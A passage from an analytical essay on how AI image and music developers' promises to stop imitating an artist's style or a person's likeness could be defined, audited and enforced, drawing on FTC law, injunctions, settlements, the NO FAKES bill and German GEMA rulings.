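| Target | Any picture that combines at least four of the five listed features, whatever its subject, and any picture that repeats the arrangement of a listed painting. Pictures that most of the panel sees as mocking her work don't count. | Any face that people who know Marrow identify as hers with the background hidden. Obvious caricatures don't count, and neither do portraits that other people request from their own photographs. |
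| Prompts tried | 500 new prompts, one picture each: 200 with her name or a misspelling, 200 that describe the features without the name, and 100 ordinary requests for illustrations. A further 3,000 in the same proportions test for near-copies. | 1,000 new prompts, one picture each: half with her name or a misspelling, and half that describe her or her job. |
| Reference set | 60 paintings from her whole career, plus 200 by other illustrators in the genre as controls. | 40 photographs, at different ages and with and without glasses, plus 1,000 pictures that the model makes from photographs of five consenting women of similar appearance. |
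| Assessor | Nine people who buy, commission or teach illustration, voting separately and without knowing where a picture came from. For near-copies, a program picks the 300 closest matches and the panel checks them. | Twenty friends and colleagues. Five of them see each picture, without prompts or filenames. |
| Threshold | Five of the nine say that the picture meets the definition. | Three of the five name Marrow without seeing a list of names. |
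| Tolerated failure rate | No more than 16 failures in the 500, and no confirmed near-copy in the 3,000. If the panel flags more than 4 of the 200 controls, the parties rewrite the list of features and repeat the test. | Her recognition rate may exceed the control rate by at most 5 points, counting the upper end of the 95 per cent interval. |
| Near neighbours | On 1,000 requests for five similar illustrators, foxes with lanterns and other stock subjects, the share of pictures showing the right style and subject may fall by at most 5 points from the original model. | Women who resemble Marrow still get accurate portraits from their own photographs, and requests for grey-haired women in round glasses still work. |

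Under these criteria, the near-copy and the astronauts count against the developer. The fox counts only if it combines four of the five features. The parody, the user's portrait and the caricature fall under the written exceptions. But the same realistic portrait would have counted if a user had typed "Ilse Marrow at a bus stop".

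## Who sets the boundary and who answers for it

The two criteria for Ilse Marrow assume that artist and developer negotiate as equals, but few real promises are made that way. Companies write most of them for their own websites, and the rest come from judges, settlements, licences and statutes. These settings differ in who decides what counts as the style or the face, and in what happens when the model produces it anyway.

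### What companies have promised

The table lists statements by five services about artists and real people.

| Service | What the company has said | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images in ChatGPT (March 2025) | It refuses requests for the style of a living artist but allows broader studio styles. Adult public figures can opt out of being depicted. | A name in the request |
| OpenAI, Sora 2 video (October 2025) | It uses a real person's voice and likeness only if the person has opted in. | The person's consent |
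| Google, music in Gemini (February 2026) | It treats a named artist as broad inspiration, does not aim to mimic anyone, and checks outputs against existing content. | A name in the request, then a match with existing music |
| ElevenLabs, synthetic voices | Customers who make its most faithful type of clone must show that the voice is their own. | The uploaded recording |
| Midjourney, images | Users may not infringe other people's rights, and the company may recover its losses from those who knowingly do. | The user's conduct |

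None of these statements specifies an assessor or a tolerated failure rate, and most of them regulate requests rather than the pictures or sounds that result. A user who describes soft colours and hand-painted clouds hasn't asked for anybody's style, so OpenAI's refusal wouldn't apply. Under the rule about living artists, ChatGPT should have declined a request for Hayao Miyazaki's style but accepted one for Studio Ghibli's, because Ghibli is a company, even though many users would have expected the same picture from both.

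Rules about requests are at least easy to check. Anyone can type "in the style of Kelly McKernan" and see whether the service refuses.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

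Under this law, a promise covers whatever reasonable customers think it covers. If a developer advertises that its model "no longer imitates Kelly McKernan", customers will probably think this includes new subjects in McKernan's style. The developer couldn't defend itself by showing that no output was substantially similar to a particular painting. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one under the policy statement. Ambiguous wording is therefore riskier for a developer in an advertisement than in a contract, where the artist has to prove what the words meant. A slogan like "we respect artists" is safer, because nobody can test it and the law treats it as puffery.

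In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53 per cent, and the company had trained or tuned its model only for academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A developer that claimed to have removed an artist's style from a model after trying only ten prompts, all naming the artist, would be open to the same complaint.

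Regulators can also make a company delete its model for breaking a promise to users. Everalbum, a photo-storage app, told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. In 2021 the FTC made it delete the pictures and the facial-recognition models it had developed with them. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, want regulators to use Section 5 in privacy cases and match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning to deleting the whole model. They also warn against accepting an incomplete technical fix in place of accountability.

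For artists, the main weakness of deception law is that only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and it usually focuses on a service's customers, not the people whose work the service imitates. For a first violation, the FTC normally obtains an order instead of a fine, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. McKernan could complain to the FTC, or try to sue under state consumer law or the federal false advertising statute, which would require proof that the claim itself had caused commercial harm.

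### What a judge can order

An artist who wins a lawsuit can ask for an injunction. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to state the injunction's terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts "in reasonable detail", without referring to the complaint or another document. The Supreme Court explained in *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974) that the rule is meant to prevent confusion and protect people from punishment for breaking an order too vague to understand.

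An order that reads "Do not generate anything substantially similar to the plaintiff's works" would probably fail this test if the developer objected, because it restates the legal standard without specifying which pictures are forbidden. In a patent case, *International Rectifier v. IXYS* (2004), the appeals court rejected an order that essentially told the defendant not to infringe. The Ninth Circuit is more lenient. It has said that it will set aside an injunction for vagueness only if the order has no reasonably specific meaning, so an order of this kind might survive there, particularly if it listed the works.

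Even if the order survived, it would be hard to enforce. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a bankruptcy case that relied on the general rules of civil contempt, the Supreme Court held that a judge may not hold someone in contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited what they did. Since three judges couldn't agree whether the two photographs of Michael Jordan were obviously different, a developer could claim such doubt about almost any borderline output, and in practice the order would forbid little more than near-copies.

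A 2001 order against the file-sharing service Napster was more useful. It required record companies to identify their songs by title, artist and at least one file name, and required Napster to block those files and likely variations of the names. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit rejected Napster's argument that the order was vague, because it required the company to search its own index for listed works. An order about Darth Vader could be equally concrete. It could describe the helmet, mask and cape, include the film stills in the order itself, and require the developer to run listed prompts after every update.

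The Napster case is less helpful on failure rates. The trial judge ordered the service to stay offline until its filter let no infringing files through, although the company said the filter was already more than 99 per cent effective. Napster never reopened in its old form. No sample of outputs can prove a failure rate of zero, so a judge who applied that standard to an image service would be ordering it to close. A workable order would set a maximum failure rate or a deadline for fixing each reported failure.

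Judges can sometimes forbid more than the law does. In trademark cases, a proven infringer may have to keep a "safe distance" from the legal line, even though an honest competitor could approach it. A judge who applied this idea to a generative model could ban every black helmet with a triangular grille, which would avoid disputes over borderline ones. That would be fair to the developer, which had broken the law, but less fair to users who wanted to draw a different masked villain.

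American judges have little experience with ordering unlearning. *Machine Unlearning*, an undated note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, reports that unlearning had not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions. The firm thinks it could, because the law of restitution already requires people to give back what they wrongly took.

### What parties agree to instead

The parties to a settlement can avoid defining similarity. Music publishers including Concord sued Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, over song lyrics. In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement about outputs while the case continued. Anthropic agreed to maintain its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to new models. It may change them as long as this doesn't materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and state in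 writing how it will fix the problem or that it doesn't intend to.

The agreement measures the guardrails against their earlier performance. Both sides can run the same prompts before and after an update and count the lyrics in the outputs, which is much easier than agreeing on how much resemblance is too much. But this standard accepts whatever failure rate the guardrails had at the start. It also works better for lyrics, where an exact match is easy to find, than it would for McKernan's style.

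When Universal Music and the music generator Udio settled in October 2025, they announced fingerprinting, filtering and a "walled garden", in which users could make and play songs but not take them elsewhere. Keeping songs on the platform limits the harm from one that resembles somebody's work, so the exact threshold for similarity matters less.

Licences often list what they cover. The agreement that Disney and OpenAI announced in December 2025 covered more than 200 characters, including Darth Vader, but excluded performers' likenesses and voices. Under those terms, a model could draw Vader but couldn't give him James Earl Jones's voice. The list shows which characters the licence covers, but somebody still has to decide whether listeners would mistake a deep, mechanical voice for Jones's.

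The 2023 agreement between the Hollywood actors' union and the studios contains one of the few contract terms that describe resemblance in detail. The term covers invented performers made with generative AI. A studio needs a real actor's consent if it puts the actor's name and a main facial feature (eyes, nose, mouth or ears) in the prompt, and the result has a recognisable version of that feature. Requiring both the prompt and the resemblance protects a studio whose invented character shares a feature with a real actor by coincidence. It would also let a studio avoid the consent requirement by describing an actor's feature in the prompt without using the actor's name.

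### The NO FAKES bill

Congress could define likeness for everyone. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give each person a right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person, in a recording or image where that person didn't perform or appear. The definition also covers a real performance that someone has materially altered.

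The definition requires a replica to be both recognisable and highly realistic. Marrow's friends would recognise her at once in the pen-and-ink caricature, but the bill wouldn't cover it because it isn't highly realistic. A crude voice clone that a narrator's family recognised might fall outside the definition for the same reason. The bill also excludes uses in news, documentary, criticism, satire and parody, with some conditions, but these exclusions don't apply to sexually explicit replicas.

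It would not require the developer of an ordinary image generator to remove anyone's likeness. The maker of a tool would be liable only if the tool is designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A service that offered clones under invented names, as Paul Lehrman says Lovo did, would presumably argue that it hadn't identified anyone.

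Most of the bill's duties fall on websites and apps that carry user uploads. After a valid notice, a platform must take the replica down as soon as is technically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly show user uploads must also remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one file or recording. A second fake of the same singer, made with the same prompt, would have a different fingerprint, so she would have to send another notice. Platforms therefore never have to judge similarity on their own initiative, and the bill states that they have no general duty to monitor.

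The person who complains decides first what counts as a replica, and the bill makes it easier to remove something than to restore it. In the version introduced in May 2026, someone who wants a parody put back has to sign a counter-notice in front of a notary. The platform may then restore the parody after 14 days, but doesn't have to. Leaving up a real replica could cost the platform $25,000 per work, or as much as $750,000 if it hadn't tried in good faith to follow the rules, while there is no penalty for wrongly taking something down. People who knowingly send false notices would owe at least $25,000 for each one, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as knowing. That should deter some careless complaints, but a platform's cheapest course is still to remove whatever anyone complains about.

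In *Tell Congress*, an appeal from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) objects that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship and miss the real privacy harms. The censorship objection is persuasive for parody, but the privacy objection is less so, because even a private person whose face appears in a realistic fake would gain a federal claim.

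The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. State laws will matter whether or not it passes, because the bill preserves claims under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

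### Europe and the copy inside the model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. In its copyright chapter, signatories commit to using appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way, prohibiting infringing uses in their terms, and giving rights holders a contact for complaints.

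The code doesn't define an infringing reproduction, so a developer has to look for the boundary in copyright law and may follow the code without finding it. Suno, a company that makes a music generator, argued in a Munich court that complying with the AI Act was enough. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument in July 2026, relying on official guidance that "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance" with copyright law.

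The same court had already decided a more basic question, whether lyrics memorised by a model count as copies under copyright law, in *GEMA v. OpenAI* on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken" (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*). ChatGPT could produce the lyrics when prompted, and the court concluded that the models had memorised them and that the memorised lyrics were copies. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it didn't matter that the models held the lyrics as probability values rather than text. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

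If that is right, suppressing outputs isn't enough for a memorised work. Even if a filter stopped ChatGPT from ever showing a line of "Atemlos", the model would still contain an unlawful copy. The developer would have to get a licence, or change or retrain the model until nobody could extract the song. It would also have to act quickly. Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT*, which works from a machine translation, reports that the judges refused OpenAI's request for a six-month grace period because the company had known about the risk of memorisation since at least 2021.

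GEMA proved that the models contained the lyrics by getting the models to output them. If a developer had a very good filter, a songwriter might have no evidence of the copy inside the model unless the court gave an expert access to the unfiltered version.

Lawyers disagree about whether a model contains copies. A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image model Stable Diffusion didn't store copies of its training photographs. The Court of Appeal was due to hear that case in November 2026. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* objects to the Munich court describing the model as storing works. Authors have an exclusive right over reproduction but not over memorisation, so it focuses on the model's ability to reproduce the work. On that view, an effective filter would help a developer much more than it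 would on the Munich court's reasoning. OpenAI appealed the Munich judgment in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending.

The Munich reasoning concerns particular songs, which limits how far it applies to removal promises. A model that can paint astronauts in Marrow's style doesn't necessarily contain any of her paintings, so the ruling helps artists much more with near-copies, and perhaps with characters, than with style.

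### One bad song in 176

In the Suno case, GEMA used prompts that gave a song's title, lyrics and musical style. It repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and submitted the most strikingly similar results, according to Simmons & Simmons. The court found the original compositions recognisable in these results, while GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls them indistinguishable from the originals.

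This is a sensible way to show that a model can reproduce a song, but it says little about how often it does. Suppose a model reproduces a song in only 1 per cent of its answers to such a prompt. The chance of at least one reproduction in 176 attempts is

1 − 0.99^176 ≈ 83 per cent

A developer could keep a promise that tolerates a 5 per cent failure rate and still produce an output that serves as evidence in a lawsuit. The parties should state whether passing the test also protects the developer from a claim over a single output. A rights holder would be unwise to agree to such protection for near-copies.

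The court rejected Suno's argument that the user was responsible because GEMA had written the prompts. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) explains that the judges considered the prompts simple and open-ended, and held that Suno's training and design largely determined the outputs. The earlier case against OpenAI had the same result. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* adds that the outputs in that case still infringed despite small changes to the lyrics.

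These rulings make it harder for a service to rely on terms like Midjourney's, at least in Germany. A company can still try to recover its losses from a user who set out to infringe, but a court may hold the company responsible too. The Suno judgment was open to appeal, and prompts that included the full lyrics were less open-ended than the court's description suggests.

### Who gains from the wording

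A vague criterion favours whoever applies it, normally the developer. Scharrenberg and Sun cite research by Jia and others in which standard tests overstated how much a language model had forgotten. The model passed on the listed texts but could still reproduce material derived from them, such as fan fiction. A developer could truthfully report that such a model had passed, and a novelist who objected could not cite any part of the criterion that it failed.

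A strict criterion burdens people who had no part in the negotiation. If Marrow and the developer agree to block every picture with violet outlines and light from below, illustrators who work in a similar way and anyone who wants to make fun of her lose a tool. None of them can sue, because neither copyright law nor the contract obliges the developer to draw anything for them. Their only protection is the clause on near neighbours, which they have to rely on Marrow and the developer to write and enforce.

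Rights holders gain most when they choose the reference set alone. YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with files that rights holders supply, suggests what can happen. In 2018 the musician Sebastian Tomczak reported that his ten-hour video of white noise had received five copyright claims. The claimants had apparently registered recordings containing white noise, which nobody owns. In the first half of 2021, Content ID produced about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed only 3.7 million, about 0.5 per cent, and won 60 per cent of those disputes. The overall error rate is probably far lower than 60 per cent, because people are likely to dispute the worst claims first, but nobody knows how many wrongful claims uploaders did not dispute.

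An artist who lists 300 paintings and a description of their common style in the reference set gets something close to ownership of the style of a whole career, which Buccafusco thinks copyright should never grant. Contracts can reasonably go beyond the law, but this one would affect nearly everyone who uses image generators if a handful of companies generate most of the world's synthetic pictures and all of them sign. The reference set should therefore go through the same filtration as a plaintiff's work in court, with a neutral expert removing unprotected elements, such as the idea of a fox with a lantern, before the list takes effect.

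### Self-certification, audits and decided examples

The cheapest arrangement is for developers to test their own models and publish the results. They already have the model, can test it after every update, and don't have to disclose trade secrets. But they also choose the prompts and benefit from passing. Self-certification is reasonable for low-stakes promises if the developer publishes enough detail for the FTC, or an illustrator who doubts the result, to repeat the test.

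An outside auditor removes some of this conflict of interest, but only if the developer doesn't control what the audit covers. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but it lets employers judge whether the law applies to their software. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. An auditor would have the same problem if a developer decided for itself which outputs fall under "McKernan's style".

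To check a developer's promise to remove a style or likeness, the auditor should write new prompts that the developer hasn't seen, test the model with and without its filters, and use a reference set that both sides have approved. The developer will usually have to pay for the audit, so the artist, or a body representing artists, should choose the auditor.

A panel for every artist would be too expensive, but an auditor can sample a developer's promises as well as the model's pictures. If a developer has made 10,000 promises, the auditor can pick 60 at random, without warning, and test each one thoroughly. If the developer has kept all 60, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the 10,000 are broken. This costs a small fraction of a full audit and gives the developer a reason to keep its promises to obscure illustrators. However, it doesn't show whether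 the model still has the style of any particular illustrator outside the sample.

A third possibility is a public body that rules on disputed outputs and publishes them with its reasons. A similar system exists for internet addresses. Since 1999, trademark owners have been able to ask a panel to take away a domain name that is "identical or confusingly similar" to their mark and was registered in bad faith. The panels publish their decisions, and the World Intellectual Property Organization, one of the bodies that run them, summarises the main lines of reasoning. Newcomers can look up, without going to court, how panels have treated a misspelling or a fan site.

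The choice of decision-maker also matters in that system. The law professor Michael Geist found in 2001 that trademark owners won about 83 per cent of cases before a single panellist and 60 per cent before panels of three. The trademark owner chooses the organisation that hears the case, and that organisation appoints the single panellist. Both sides have a say in who sits on a panel of three. Part of the gap may exist because domain holders with strong cases were more willing to pay for a larger panel. Even so, a body that hears removal disputes shouldn't let one side pick the judges.

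Published examples would help most with characters and faces. A developer would learn more from rulings on a hundred pictures of Darth Vader, masked knights and children in costumes than from the words "substantially similar", and assessors could practise on the pictures before a test. The body would have to keep some examples secret, or developers would tune their models and filters to the public ones. It would also need consent before publishing fakes of private people. Examples about one artist's style might not apply to another's, because a colour scheme can matter in one painting and not in the next.

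If the body were part of the government, its rulings should bind only developers that had made a promise. Deciding whether a company had kept its promise would be much closer to what the FTC already does. If the agency instead told every image service which lawful styles to block, it would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

These arrangements can work together. The developer tests itself after each update, an auditor checks a random sample of promises every year, and disputed pictures go to the public body. The developer remains liable to the rights holder for a near-copy, and the auditor's report shouldn't excuse it. If the model occasionally still produces an artist's style, the artist might accept a quick correction instead of damages, as long as the developer stays within the agreed rate. This is a version of the best-efforts standard with a numerical limit. Users need a remedy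 too. A woman who looks like Marrow and can't get a portrait from her own photograph has no claim under any of the laws described here, so the promise should give her someone to complain to and set a deadline for the developer to answer.
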